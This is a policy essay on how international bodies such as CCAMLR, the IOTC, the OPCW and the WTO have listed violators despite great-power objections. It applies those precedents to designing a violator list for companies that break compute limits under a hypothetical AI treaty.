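The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) regulates fishing around Antarctica. Its 27 members, 26 states and the European Union, decide all matters of substance by consensus. CCAMLR keeps two lists of vessels involved in illegal, unreported and unregulated (IUU) fishing, one for vessels from states that have joined its convention and one for vessels from other countries.

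On 19 January 2020, a New Zealand patrol aircraft photographed a Russian vessel, the Palmer, in a part of the Ross Sea region closed to fishing. The Palmer was moving slowly over a good fishing ground, while its satellite tracking system placed it nearly 800 nautical miles away. New Zealand concluded that the vessel had falsified its position and proposed adding it to the list, according to CCAMLR's *Report of the Thirty-Ninth Meeting of the Commission* (2020).

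The flag state of an accused vessel has until 1 September to comment, and CCAMLR asks for verifiable tracking data to support a denial. Russia replied that its data and scientific observers' reports put the ship elsewhere, and that a port inspection in Busan, South Korea, had found nothing wrong. It also said that someone had altered the photographs' embedded data the day after the flight. New Zealand answered that the camera recorded the time and position automatically and that Russia had received the full-resolution images. The EU complained that Russia had not shared the tracking data that members had repeatedly requested. According to Dialogue Earth's *Controversy over Russian vessel in Antarctica reveals CCAMLR shortcomings*, Russia had given the data to the secretariat but would not let it publish them.

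China thanked New Zealand for its work against illegal fishing but pointed out that CCAMLR had rules for inspections at sea and in port but none for aerial surveillance. Other members thought the existing rules were good enough. China's procedural point was fair. An agreed standard for aerial photographs would have removed part of Russia's defence, but Russia could still have blocked the listing, as it did. Britain recalled that Russia had protected another of its vessels in the same way in 2006.

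The members agreed to form an online group to exchange information about the Palmer. A year later New Zealand reported that nobody had set it up. At the compliance committee's meeting in October 2025, members were still asking Russia for outstanding information, and Russia was still demanding the original photographs (CCAMLR (2025)).

CCAMLR can list a member's vessel when the flag state accepts the accusation. At its 2020 meeting, it listed the Nika, a Panamanian-flagged vessel that had fished without a licence, on Panama's recommendation. In 2021 it listed the El Shaddai, a South African vessel, according to the Antarctic conservation coalition ASOC (2022).

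The obvious reform is to exclude the flag state from decisions about its own vessels. *Combating IUU Fishing* (2015), a review for the International Seafood Sustainability Foundation, recommended this for the bodies that manage tuna. CCAMLR would need consensus to make the change. Its rules of procedure treat the question of whether a matter is one of substance as a matter of substance, so a member cannot avoid the consensus requirement by calling the reform procedural.

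CCAMLR makes one exception, for members that fall behind on their contributions. In 2020 Brazil was more than two years behind, and the other members agreed that it could join the discussion but not block a consensus. A member accused of a violation keeps its power to block.

### Britain and China used the same protection

Like Russia, Britain is a permanent member of the Security Council that has kept its vessels off a fisheries list. In October 2025 CCAMLR's compliance committee considered two British-flagged vessels, the Argos Helena and the Nordic Prince, which catch toothfish around South Georgia. Argentina and Russia wanted to list them, but Britain refused, and the committee recorded that it had no consensus.

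The case against the British ships was more complicated than the one against the Palmer. CCAMLR had set a catch limit for the waters they fished, but Russia blocked its renewal in 2021. Argentina argued that nobody may fish there without a limit, and said that other countries had stopped. Britain replied that its ships fished lawfully under British regulations and in line with CCAMLR's measures. Argentina also disputes Britain's sovereignty over South Georgia, so Britain would have weakened its territorial claim by accepting the listing.

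Russia had therefore helped create the gap in the rules and then asked CCAMLR to list the ships that fished while the gap existed. Something similar could happen under an AI treaty whose computing limit lapsed every year unless all parties renewed it.

In February 2023, China used the consensus practice of the South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation (SPRFMO) to block a United States proposal to list two vessels, according to a news item carried by SPREP, the Pacific islands' environment programme. The vessels, the Zhou Yu 929 and the Pu Yuan 755, both operated from the Chinese port of Zhoushan. SPRFMO's final 2023 list contained no vessels. CCAMLR's *2025/26 Contracting Party IUU Vessel List* (2025) was also empty, although Argentina had warned the compliance committee that an empty list would be unfair to the countries that had given up fishing around South Georgia.

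Governments can still apply pressure from outside. Dialogue Earth notes that countries that buy a lot of fish can warn or penalise a state that shields its fleet, as the EU did some years ago to make South Korea change its policy on distant-water fishing. Argentina told the 2025 meeting that the main importer of South Georgia toothfish had stopped buying it. This kind of pressure requires no vote and works on a fleet that depends on foreign customers.

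CCAMLR's rule has not changed since. Its members met in Hobart from 19 to 30 October 2026 and failed to agree on new marine protected areas, which China and Russia opposed, or on new rules for catching krill (UA.News' *CCAMLR fails to agree on marine protected areas and krill rules*).

### A fisheries body that can vote

The Indian Ocean Tuna Commission (IOTC) also keeps a list of vessels, but a single member cannot block a decision about it. The procedure, in IOTC's *Resolution 24/03*, runs through these steps:

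1. A member that has evidence against a vessel sends it to the secretariat at least 70 days before the yearly meeting of the compliance committee.
2. The secretariat circulates a draft list, and the flag state can reply until 15 days before the meeting.
3. The committee drops the vessel if the flag state shows that it obeyed the rules, or that it has already punished the offence severely enough to deter others. If the flag state shows neither, or says nothing, the committee must recommend listing.
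4. If the committee cannot agree, the vessel stays on the provisional list and the full Commission decides.
5. The Commission tries to reach consensus. If it fails, it votes, and two-thirds of the members present and voting can change the list.

When members of a UN sanctions committee disagree about a name, it stays off the list unless someone takes the case to the Council. Here, disagreement in the committee sends the case to a vote. The accused government also has to respond, and its silence counts against it.

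The third step gives a government a reason to punish its own vessels. In 2025 Indonesia described what it had done about five accused vessels, and the compliance committee recommended leaving them off the list (IOTC 2025). Given the same option, an AI company's home government could deal with a violation itself and spare the company a listing.

Once a vessel is on the list, members must refuse it entry to their ports except for inspection or in an emergency. They must also forbid chartering it, refuse it their flag unless it has truly changed owners, and ban imports of its tuna. One body's listing can also lead another to list the same vessel. In 2025 the Commission added a Philippine vessel because the equivalent body for the western Pacific had listed it.

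The hardest recent test of the voting rule began in 2025, when India asked the Commission to take 26 Indian vessels off the list. The EU and Britain had questions, and the Commission put off the decision until India answered them formally. At the next meeting, in May 2026, members agreed to remove three of the vessels. A scrap dealer had bought one, although India had no official records or photographs of its destruction. The British government had taken possession of the other two.

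India then asked for a secret ballot on the remaining 23 vessels, and Pakistan and Bangladesh seconded the request. Nine members voted in favour, nine voted against and four abstained (IOTC (2026)). India needed 12 of the 18 votes cast for or against, so the vessels stayed on the list. India promised to keep working on the matter with other members before the next meeting. The ISSF welcomed the decision, saying flag states had not done enough about the vessels.

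India has more people than any other country and a large fishing fleet, but it could not change the list with nine votes, which was half the total. Adding a vessel requires a two-thirds majority, just as removing one does, so the same nine votes would have been more than enough to keep 23 new vessels off the list. A great power with many trading partners could probably collect the votes to block a listing, since it would need just over a third. All the vessels that the Commission added in 2025 and 2026 were listed by agreement, so those meetings did not test whether members would vote to list a vessel while its government objected.

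The secret ballot makes such a vote more likely, because a small state can vote against a large neighbour without the neighbour finding out. It also hides votes traded for favours.

The IOTC's founding agreement also lets members who lose a vote on a binding resolution avoid being bound by objecting to it. In February 2023, 16 of the 30 members voted for new limits on drifting devices that attract fish. Europêche's *Coastal states seriously concerned by IOTC's vote for a FAD ban* (2023) reports that within six weeks Comoros, Oman, Somalia and Kenya, which had originally led the proposal, had objected, and Seychelles had said it would do the same. Europêche represents European fishing companies and opposed the limits, but the objections are on record. In May 2026 the Commission passed new catch limits for yellowfin tuna by 21 votes to one, with four abstentions, and members immediately noted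 their right to object.

### Naming the users of chemical weapons

In the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a majority of members was able to act after a veto in the Security Council. A joint UN-OPCW team had blamed Syria's government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed renewing the team's mandate that November.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW's highest body, a conference of all its member states, can decide by two-thirds of the members present and voting if it can't reach consensus within 24 hours. Britain and other governments called a special session, and on 27 June 2018 the conference voted 82 to 24 to let OPCW staff identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign blame. Later that year it opposed the budget that paid for this work and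 was outvoted again.

In April 2020 the team concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah three years earlier. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons. Syria did not comply. On 21 April 2021 the conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote and hold office in the organisation, the first time any member had lost these rights.

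This was a mild penalty for using nerve gas. Syria remained a member of the OPCW and kept disputing its findings, and Bashar al-Assad's government had still not fully accounted for its chemical weapons when it fell in December 2024. The conference can also recommend collective measures to its members, but only the Security Council, where Russia has a veto, can impose measures that bind all states.

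The OPCW has also never used the rule against Russia as it did against Syria. Its laboratories confirmed which nerve agent poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, in 2018, but left it to Britain to say who was responsible. Russia did face a smaller consequence in November 2023, when it failed to win re-election to the Executive Council.

### Findings that go to the Security Council

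The IAEA needs an even smaller majority. Its 35-member board can find that a country has broken its agreement to let inspectors check its nuclear material if more members vote for the finding than against it. No member has a veto. If the board makes that finding, the agency's statute requires it to report the case to the Security Council.

Two cases show how much the effect of an IAEA board report depends on the Security Council's response. In February 2006 the board voted 27 to three, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Council. Russia and China voted in favour, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. In June 2011 the board voted 17 to six, with 11 abstentions, to report Syria for secretly building a reactor at Dair Alzour, which Israel had bombed in 2007. Russia and China voted against, and the Council took no action, although the board's finding was just as valid as the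 one on Iran.

On 12 June 2025 the board again found Iran in breach, by 19 votes to three with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against. Their opposition mattered less than in 2011, because Britain, France and Germany could use the snapback clause, which they did 11 weeks later. They did not need the board's finding to do so, but it made their complaint easier to defend.

Iran cut back its cooperation with inspectors after the vote. The finding alone does not explain the change, because Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the day after the vote and the United States joined the attacks nine days later. Still, a monitoring body that depends on a state for access can lose that access after naming the state as a violator.

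### Two bodies without treaty sanctions

The FATF, which sets the standards against money laundering, has no treaty and decides by consensus. Its blacklist is nevertheless one of the most effective lists in international politics. The FATF asks all countries to apply extra checks to business with blacklisted countries, and banks tend to avoid those countries. At the end of 2025 the blacklist contained North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, and the FATF also called for counter-measures against the first two.

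Consensus at the FATF may be looser than at CCAMLR. When the United States and its allies sought to put Pakistan on the FATF's milder "grey list" in 2018, press reports said that three members would have to object to block the listing. China and Saudi Arabia resisted at first but gave way, and Pakistan went on the list that June. Under that threshold, a great power would need two partners to protect an ally.

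On 24 February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the FATF suspended Russia's membership, barring it from meetings. Ukraine also asked the FATF to blacklist Russia, which would have obliged banks in countries such as India and China to treat Russian business as high-risk. By the end of 2025, the FATF had not done so. Its members could agree to exclude Russia from meetings, but not to impose a penalty that would have hurt many of their own economies.

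CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, has a comparable tool that applies to governments. Its Standing Committee can recommend, by simple majority, that all 185 parties stop trading with a country in some or all of the protected species. In March 2023 the convention's secretariat announced such a suspension against Mexico, which had failed to produce an adequate plan to stop the illegal fishing that was killing the vaquita, a nearly extinct porpoise. Mexico submitted a better plan, and the suspension ended within three weeks.

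The committee got Japan, a richer country, to stop landing meat from sei whales caught on the high seas, but Japan found a way around the rules. In October 2018 the committee concluded that the landings broke the convention, and Japan promised to end them. Two months later Japan announced that it would leave a different body, the International Whaling Commission. In 2019 it resumed commercial whaling in its own waters, where the CITES rule on catches from the high seas does not apply.

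### A ruling that nobody can hear on appeal

The World Trade Organization (WTO) gives a powerful defendant the least say over the verdict. When one member sues another, a panel of experts decides the case, and the members adopt its report unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. This rule, called reverse consensus, also applies when the winner asks for permission to retaliate, and it protects the Ombudsperson's recommendations on the 1267 list.

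The WTO's dispute process has worked against the United States. In October 2020 the WTO authorised the EU to impose tariffs on about $4 billion of American goods a year over subsidies to the aircraft maker Boeing, and the EU did so the next month. The United States had won a similar case over Airbus a year earlier. The two sides suspended their tariffs in 2021.

The losing side in a WTO dispute can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats and needs three members to hear a case. WTO members fill the seats by ordinary consensus, so any one of them can block an appointment. From 2017 the United States blocked every appointment, arguing that the judges had exceeded their powers and missed their deadlines. The Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019, and the last member's term ended in November 2020. Most WTO members have since backed a proposal to start filling the seats, but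 the United States has repeatedly rejected it.

A WTO panel report cannot take effect while an appeal is pending, and the Appellate Body now has no judges, so a losing government can block a ruling by appealing it. In December 2022, panels ruled that American tariffs on steel and aluminium broke WTO rules, in cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. The United States appealed the following month, so the rulings have no legal force. Other countries have also blocked rulings this way.

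Since 2020, some WTO members, including the EU, China, Japan and Britain, have filled the gap among themselves by agreeing to send appeals to arbitrators they choose. The United States has not joined, so the arrangement does not cover its disputes.

### What objectors do after they lose

| Body and rule | Case | Result | What the objector did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCAMLR: consensus | Russia's Palmer, 2020 | No listing | Went on disputing the photographs |
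| IOTC: two-thirds vote | 23 Indian vessels, 2026 (9–9–4) | Vessels stayed on the list | Promised further talks |
| OPCW: two-thirds vote | Syria, 2021 (87–15–34) | Loss of vote and office | Stayed a member without declaring all its weapons |
| IAEA: simple majority | Syria, 2011 (17–6–11) | Report to the Council | Russia and China opposed action there |
| FATF: consensus | Russia, 2023 | Suspension, no blacklisting | Went on lobbying against a blacklisting |
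| CITES: simple majority if needed | Japan's whaling, 2018 | Finding of non-compliance | Moved its whaling to its own waters |
| WTO: reverse consensus | US metal tariffs, 2022 | Ruling against the United States | Appealed to a body without judges |

Treaty bodies have overcome objections by simple majority, two-thirds vote and reverse consensus, but few of the resulting decisions seriously penalized a great power. The OPCW took away a member's vote, and the IAEA referred its finding to the Security Council, where the objectors had a veto. The IOTC combines a vote with a real commercial penalty, but the penalty falls on small fishing boats. The main exception is the tariffs that the WTO authorized against the United States, which had helped design the dispute system and had won cases under it.

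The objectors mostly stayed inside the organisation and used the decisions that still needed their consent. The United States could not stop a WTO ruling, so it blocked the appointment of judges. Russia and China later did the same with the appointment of experts on Iran. Russia also tried to block funding for the OPCW's investigators, but failed because the budget was subject to the same two-thirds vote as the decision to create them. At both the WTO and the OPCW, the majority had already won the main decision, so the outcome depended on the voting rule for the supporting one.

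Britain, China and Russia each kept their own vessels off a fisheries list in a body that worked by consensus. In the cases above, members never voted to list a company or ship from one of the five permanent members over its government's objection.

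## Could an AI treaty body keep a list no great power can block?

Governments can write a treaty under which no single state can block a company's listing, but the treaty cannot force a great power to apply the list at home or remain a member. Whether a listing hurts the company therefore depends on who supplies its chips, computing power and banking, and for the leading American developers most of those suppliers are American.

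For AI, the great powers that matter most are the United States and China. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses the research group Epoch AI's sample of 164 frontier models released in 2025. Chinese organisations released 79 of them and American organisations 68, together about nine in ten.

### Four places to block a list

A government that opposes a listing can vote against it, obstruct the appointment or funding of the investigators, refuse to renew their mandate, or decline to apply the list on its own territory.

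| Point | How a state blocks it | Rule that would prevent this | What the state can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting a listing | Objects in a body that needs consensus | A vote, or reverse consensus | Lobby other members |
| Appointing and funding investigators | Rejects every candidate, or holds up the budget | Candidates take their seats unless two-thirds reject them; two-thirds can pass a budget | Stop paying, or refuse the investigators entry |
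| Renewing the mandate | Vetoes the renewal, or threatens to | A mandate with no end date | Leave the treaty |
| Applying the list at home | Passes no law, or does not enforce it | None | Not applicable |

Treaty drafters can address the first three points, but they have to address them all at once. Otherwise an objector will use whichever one they leave unaddressed, as the United States did at the WTO and Russia and China did over Iran.

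Funding is harder to protect from a great power than appointments are, because a member can refuse to pay even after the budget passes. If dues were based on the size of each economy, the United States and China would owe the most, and either could leave the inspectors short of money by withholding its share. Members could pay two or three years' costs into a reserve when they join, which would fund inspections during a dispute.

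No voting rule deals with the fourth point, because the company's own government writes the laws that matter most to it.

### One company and 21 votes

Suppose the treaty has a council of 21 members. Inspectors accuse a company of training a model above the agreed limit, and its home state, a powerful council member, wants to keep it off the list. No government has proposed this council. The numbers below are arithmetic, and the remarks about how governments would use each rule are inferred from their behaviour in other bodies.

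| Design | What it takes to stop the listing |
|---|---|
| Consensus | One member, so the home state can do it alone |
| Two-thirds of all members | Eight members: the home state and seven others |
| Two-thirds, with the home state excluded | Seven of the other 20 |
| Reverse consensus | All 21, including the accuser |
| Automatic trigger | No vote can stop it; the inspectors' finding has to be wrong |
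| Snapback-style clause | A vote to keep the penalties suspended, which the accuser can veto |
| List kept by willing states | The members of the group, which the home state has not joined |

Two-thirds of 21 is 14, so eight opponents can block a listing. Excluding the home state from the vote doesn't make a listing easier to pass, because two-thirds of 20 is a little over 13 and the listing still needs 14 votes from the same 20 governments. Either way, the home state needs seven other governments to oppose the listing.

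Excluding the home state from the vote matters more when abstentions don't count. If 12 members vote for the listing, six vote against and two abstain, 12 of 18 is exactly two-thirds, so the company is listed. If the home state also votes against, 12 of 19 is not enough. Under consensus, exclusion stops the home state from blocking the listing itself, but an ally can still do so, since any of the other 20 members can object.

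Seven allies are not many for a great power to find. Akimitsu cites the economist Albert Hirschman's 1945 argument that a large state can turn its smaller partners' dependence on trade into political power. A simple-majority rule would make listings harder to block, because the home state would need ten others to vote with it. But if a listing passed by 11 votes to ten, the ten governments that voted against it would have a reason to apply it half-heartedly.

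Under reverse consensus, even 20 of the 21 governments, including the company's home state, could not stop a listing they thought was weak. That gives the power to whoever brings the case. If any member could bring one, the United States could list every Chinese laboratory in the treaty's first week, and China could do the same to the American ones. To prevent this, an independent panel would have to find a violation first, as WTO panels do. A milder version would let 14 of the 21 members stop a listing after the panel's finding, so the home state would need 13 others on its side instead of seven.

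### Letting the inspectors decide

An automatic trigger goes further and removes the council from the decision. The treaty would specify a few facts, such as a training run above the limit or an operator's refusal to admit inspectors, and a company would go on the list as soon as the inspectors certified one of them.

The home government would then dispute the measurement, as Russia did when New Zealand photographed a Russian fishing vessel. Agreeing on the instruments beforehand would help, as would requiring a technical panel to rule on any challenge within a couple of weeks. The harder problem is that inspectors can certify only the violations they find.

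In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for international AI agreements and divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing the misuse of chips in monitored facilities, making sure new chips go to such facilities, and finding hidden chips. They expect current methods to be technically sufficient for the first two. Finding hidden chips becomes intractable as the computing power needed for a violation falls.

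Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Using public sources, Epoch AI located the buildings that hold 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. It looked only for large sites, so a treaty body with intelligence reports and a right of inspection would do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, leaving out the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, where a home government would resist.

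An automatic trigger would therefore work better against companies that keep their chips under monitoring than against those that hide them. A treaty could partly address this by making it a violation to hide chips. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues prohibits anyone from holding more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors who found a larger unmonitored cluster would not have to prove what it had been used to compute to establish a violation.

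The chips themselves cannot yet provide reliable evidence of violations either. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, calls for mechanisms that distinguish training a model from running one. It describes the existing work as prototypes and demonstrations, and says such mechanisms must withstand attacks by states. Until they do, a chip reading would be a poor basis for automatic sanctions, because either the accused or the accusing government could have tampered with it.

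### A snapback for AI companies

The Iran snapback worked because the sanctions already existed and the Council had only suspended them. In an AI version, the parties would need to agree in advance on penalties for each other's large developers, such as a ban on chip sales, and suspend them while the developers kept to the limits. Any party could give notice of a violation, and the penalties would return unless the council voted to keep them suspended, a vote the accuser could veto.

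Iran had no power to restore penalties on Britain, France or Germany. Under an AI treaty, China could restore penalties on an American developer, and the United States could respond the same day by restoring them on a Chinese one. Fear of retaliation might restrain both governments, as it does nuclear powers. Or the first serious accusation could lead both to restore penalties and end the treaty.

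The clause would also need a procedure for lifting penalties, which the Iran version lacks. Without one, a company that stopped its prohibited training run might stay under penalties for years. An independent reviewer like the Ombudsperson would solve this problem for a single company. A 30-day notice period would be too long, since a developer could use it to finish the run.

Getting the clause ratified would be the hardest part, because a government would have to approve penalties on its own leading developer before that company had done anything wrong.

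### A list without the accused

States that want a list can also make one among themselves. The closest equivalent in AI is Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains that began in December 2025. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the State Department announced on 15 November 2026 that the United States and nine partners had signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. The partners are Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They promise to work together against the theft or smuggling of AI technologies that could pose significant national security risks.

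The declaration sets up a framework for cooperation and has no blacklist, but the signers could add one without asking China. The group would still lack two important suppliers, the Netherlands and Taiwan, which did not sign. China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, has already objected to dividing countries along ideological lines and to "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI.

She has a point about a violator list. A US-led group could name Chinese companies and smugglers in small states, but it would be very unlikely to name an American developer.

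National measures need even less agreement and can be very narrow. In the autumn of 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove the Chinese AI company DeepSeek's products from their systems. *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports the order and adds that Microsoft had already made one of DeepSeek's models available to its cloud customers. Microsoft went on selling access to the model after the order.

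### What the law allows

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (United Nations, *Treaty Series*, 1980) limits what a treaty can impose on states outside it. Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a state without its consent. Under Article 35, an outside state takes on a duty only if the parties intend this and that state expressly accepts the duty in writing. According to a legal commentary on *Article 34*, the rule comes from the sovereignty and independence of states and is not absolute.

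An AI treaty body could still list anyone in the world, including a company based in a state that has not joined the treaty. Only the parties would have to act, for example by no longer selling to the company.

Under Article 103, an AI treaty would also rank below the UN Charter. If a company's home state complained that a freeze under the AI treaty broke a trade agreement, the government that froze the money could not cite Article 103 in its defence, as it could with UN sanctions. It would probably rely instead on the national security exceptions that trade agreements usually contain.

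In theory, the Security Council could also order states to ignore the AI list. But any permanent member could veto that resolution, so the United States and China could each block such a resolution if the other proposed it.

The last legal limit on such a list is that a state can withdraw from the treaty. On 7 January 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum listing 66 bodies and agreements for the United States to leave (Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, 2026). They include the UN climate convention, according to McBrien's *Trump Orders U.S. Withdrawal from International Organizations and Treaties* (2026). Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026) notes that the practical effect is hard to measure because the administration had already stopped taking part in some of them. Still, a government willing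 to leave dozens of bodies at once would need little provocation to leave an AI treaty body that had listed a major American company.

Drafters can reduce the benefit of leaving the treaty. The treaty could keep a listing in force after the home state withdrew. This would not breach Article 34, since the duty to act would fall on the remaining parties. The treaty could also treat the departing state as a non-party for chip sales from the day it left. Both measures depend on the remaining parties having something the departing state needs.

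### Who would have to apply the list

Akimitsu's study identifies who holds that power by measuring how concentrated each step in the AI supply chain is. It uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and US regulators treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Frontier model providers, the businesses the public hears most about, are the least concentrated. They score about 1,150, measured by use on one platform, while several of the inputs they depend on score far higher.

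| Input | Main suppliers | Index | Where a cutoff would need support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML, all of them | 10,000 | Netherlands |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory | TSMC, about 90% | 8,100 | Taiwan |
| Making the most advanced processors | Factories in Taiwan, 92% | – | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, all of it | 4,174 | South Korea, United States |
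| AI chips as finished products | Nvidia, about 86% | – | United States |
| Cloud computing | Three companies, 63% | 1,410 | United States |
| Gallium, a metal used in chips | China, 99% | 9,804 | China |

Most of these companies are in the United States or countries friendly to it. China claims Taiwan and would not accept it as a party to a treaty, but Taiwan's authorities could apply the list under their own law without joining.

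Payments run through hubs too. Akimitsu cites the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who described how a state with jurisdiction over the centre of a global network can shut rivals out and watch what passes through. American banks are at the centre of the dollar system, so a company could still use the world's main currency if the United States did not join a freeze.

A list could therefore hurt a Chinese developer by cutting off its access to American chips. China makes its own AI chips, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, its leading designer, will still be far behind Nvidia in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as China could supply that year, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. But the United States already restricts chip sales to Chinese companies, and a developer that has lost most of its access to American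 chips has less to fear from a list that threatens to cut off the rest.

Enforcing a listing against an American developer would depend almost entirely on the American government. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. If the United States ignored a listing, those cloud companies could keep renting to the listed developer.

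Other governments would have some leverage in that case. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that nobody in this supply chain is self-sufficient, since American chip designers and cloud companies depend on factories, memory and assembly in Asia, and the factories depend on foreign equipment. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan could in principle slow an American developer by refusing new chips to the cloud companies that serve it. But they would be very unlikely to try it, because it would hurt all the other customers of those clouds and because South Korea and Taiwan rely on American military support.

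China, too, could punish governments that listed one of its companies, by restricting gallium exports. It put those exports under licence in 2023 and banned gallium sales to the United States in 2024. Akimitsu argues that the danger from such a bottleneck is losing the material altogether, because even a large rise in its price barely changes the cost of a chip.

This leverage may shrink. Yoon et al. (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warn that every scheme for controlling AI through chips depends on a few companies making them, and that China is investing heavily to change that. *The Closing Window* urges governments to preserve this concentration by allowing chip-making equipment only into countries likely to accept inspections later. That would keep a list powerful for longer, but the United States and its partners would hold most of that power, and China would have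 even more reason to build its own supply.

### Would the United States or China accept such a rule?

Neither government has offered anything close to it. In September 2026 they agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the nearly identical words they used. VOA reported that by mid-November the channel was not yet working and contacts still ran mostly through senior officials. Later that month President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions that involve AI. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. None of these promises to talk and show restraint comes with inspections or penalties.

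*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives a reason to think the two governments could still accept verified limits. It argues that if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, as the usual case for racing assumes, then a race invites attack by the rival, raises the risk of losing control of the system, and concentrates power dangerously at home. On these assumptions, each state would prefer that nobody built superintelligence and would race only because it expected the other to. The paper calls this a trust dilemma, as distinct from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does.

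If Katzke and Futerman are right, a violator list would be useful to both governments, because each would learn reliably when the other's companies broke the limit. Their argument depends heavily on governments seeing superintelligence as a threat to their survival. A government that mainly expects faster growth and better weapons has less to gain from restraint. They also assume that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and would not be integrated with the economy. That describes a secret state laboratory better than OpenAI or Anthropic, which sell access to their models to ordinary customers. Listing such a company would do more economic damage at home than they account for.

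Finke expects governments' willingness to sign to depend heavily on how far the leading state is ahead of the next one. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and they list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of the agreement they propose.

On this evidence, neither government would accept an open-ended power to list its leading developer. A narrower rule has a better chance. The inspectors would first have to measure a run above the agreed limit. The home government would then get a short time to stop the run and punish the company, as flag states can with fishing vessels. Any listing would end once the run had stopped. A company could then be listed only if its government had decided to protect it. The government would still lose the ability to protect the company without an official finding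 that it was doing so.

### The case for keeping the veto

The economists Maggi and Morelli (2003) give the best formal argument for it in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*. They start from the fact that nobody can force a government to obey a vote it has lost. In their model, a joint action brings each member a benefit of B. It costs supporters L, which is less than B, and opponents H, which is more than B.

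If somebody could enforce decisions, the members would do best on average by acting whenever at least N × (H − B) ÷ (H − L) of them, rounded up, were in favour. Here N is the number of members, B is the benefit to each, and L and H are the low and high costs a member might face. Suppose there are two members, the benefit is 1, and their costs are 0.5 and 1.2. The supporter gains 0.5 and the opponent loses 0.2, so they should act because their combined gain is 0.3, even though only one of them wants to.

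Without enforcement, the opponent will accept losing that 0.2 only if it expects to gain more from later cooperation. Maggi and Morelli show that governments will obey a majority rule when they care enough about the future. When they don't, unanimity is the best rule they will obey. In a middle range between these cases, an organisation that decides both important and minor matters does best with unanimity for the important ones and a majority for the rest.

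For the council of 21, the formula gives a threshold of six supporters when opponents' costs are 1.2. If shutting down a leading developer cost its home state and any other opponents 3 each, the threshold would rise to 17. So even with perfect enforcement, high stakes call for something closer to unanimity, and the great powers' ability to ignore the vote is another reason to require it.

The model does not fit a violator list perfectly. Its basic version assumes that an action fails unless every member takes part, but a chip ban can work if the main suppliers join it. It also assumes that members are alike and do not know which side of future disputes they will be on. The United States and China already know that their companies are the likely targets of a limit on frontier training.

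*Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations* (Caro-Burnett, 2020) drops the assumption that members are alike. The best arrangement that holds without enforcement then gives them unequal voting power, and in some cases it looks much like the Security Council. In those cases the model counts only the founding powers' welfare, so the result shows why founders might design such a body but does not settle whether everyone else should want it.

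The political argument for a veto is that it keeps great powers in the organisation, because they know it cannot act against them, and stops a majority from committing everyone to a confrontation with a nuclear-armed state. This mattered a great deal in 1945. A violator list carries less danger of war, since governments would be asked only to stop trading with a company. But a great power could retaliate with trade measures, which would hurt small members most.

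One argument against a veto is that the United States and China could each use it to protect their own companies. That would keep the organisations behind 147 of the 164 frontier models in the 2025 sample off the list. A chip broker or a start-up in a small country would be listed for breaking rules that the largest developers could break without being listed. The governments of those small countries would then have less reason to admit inspectors.

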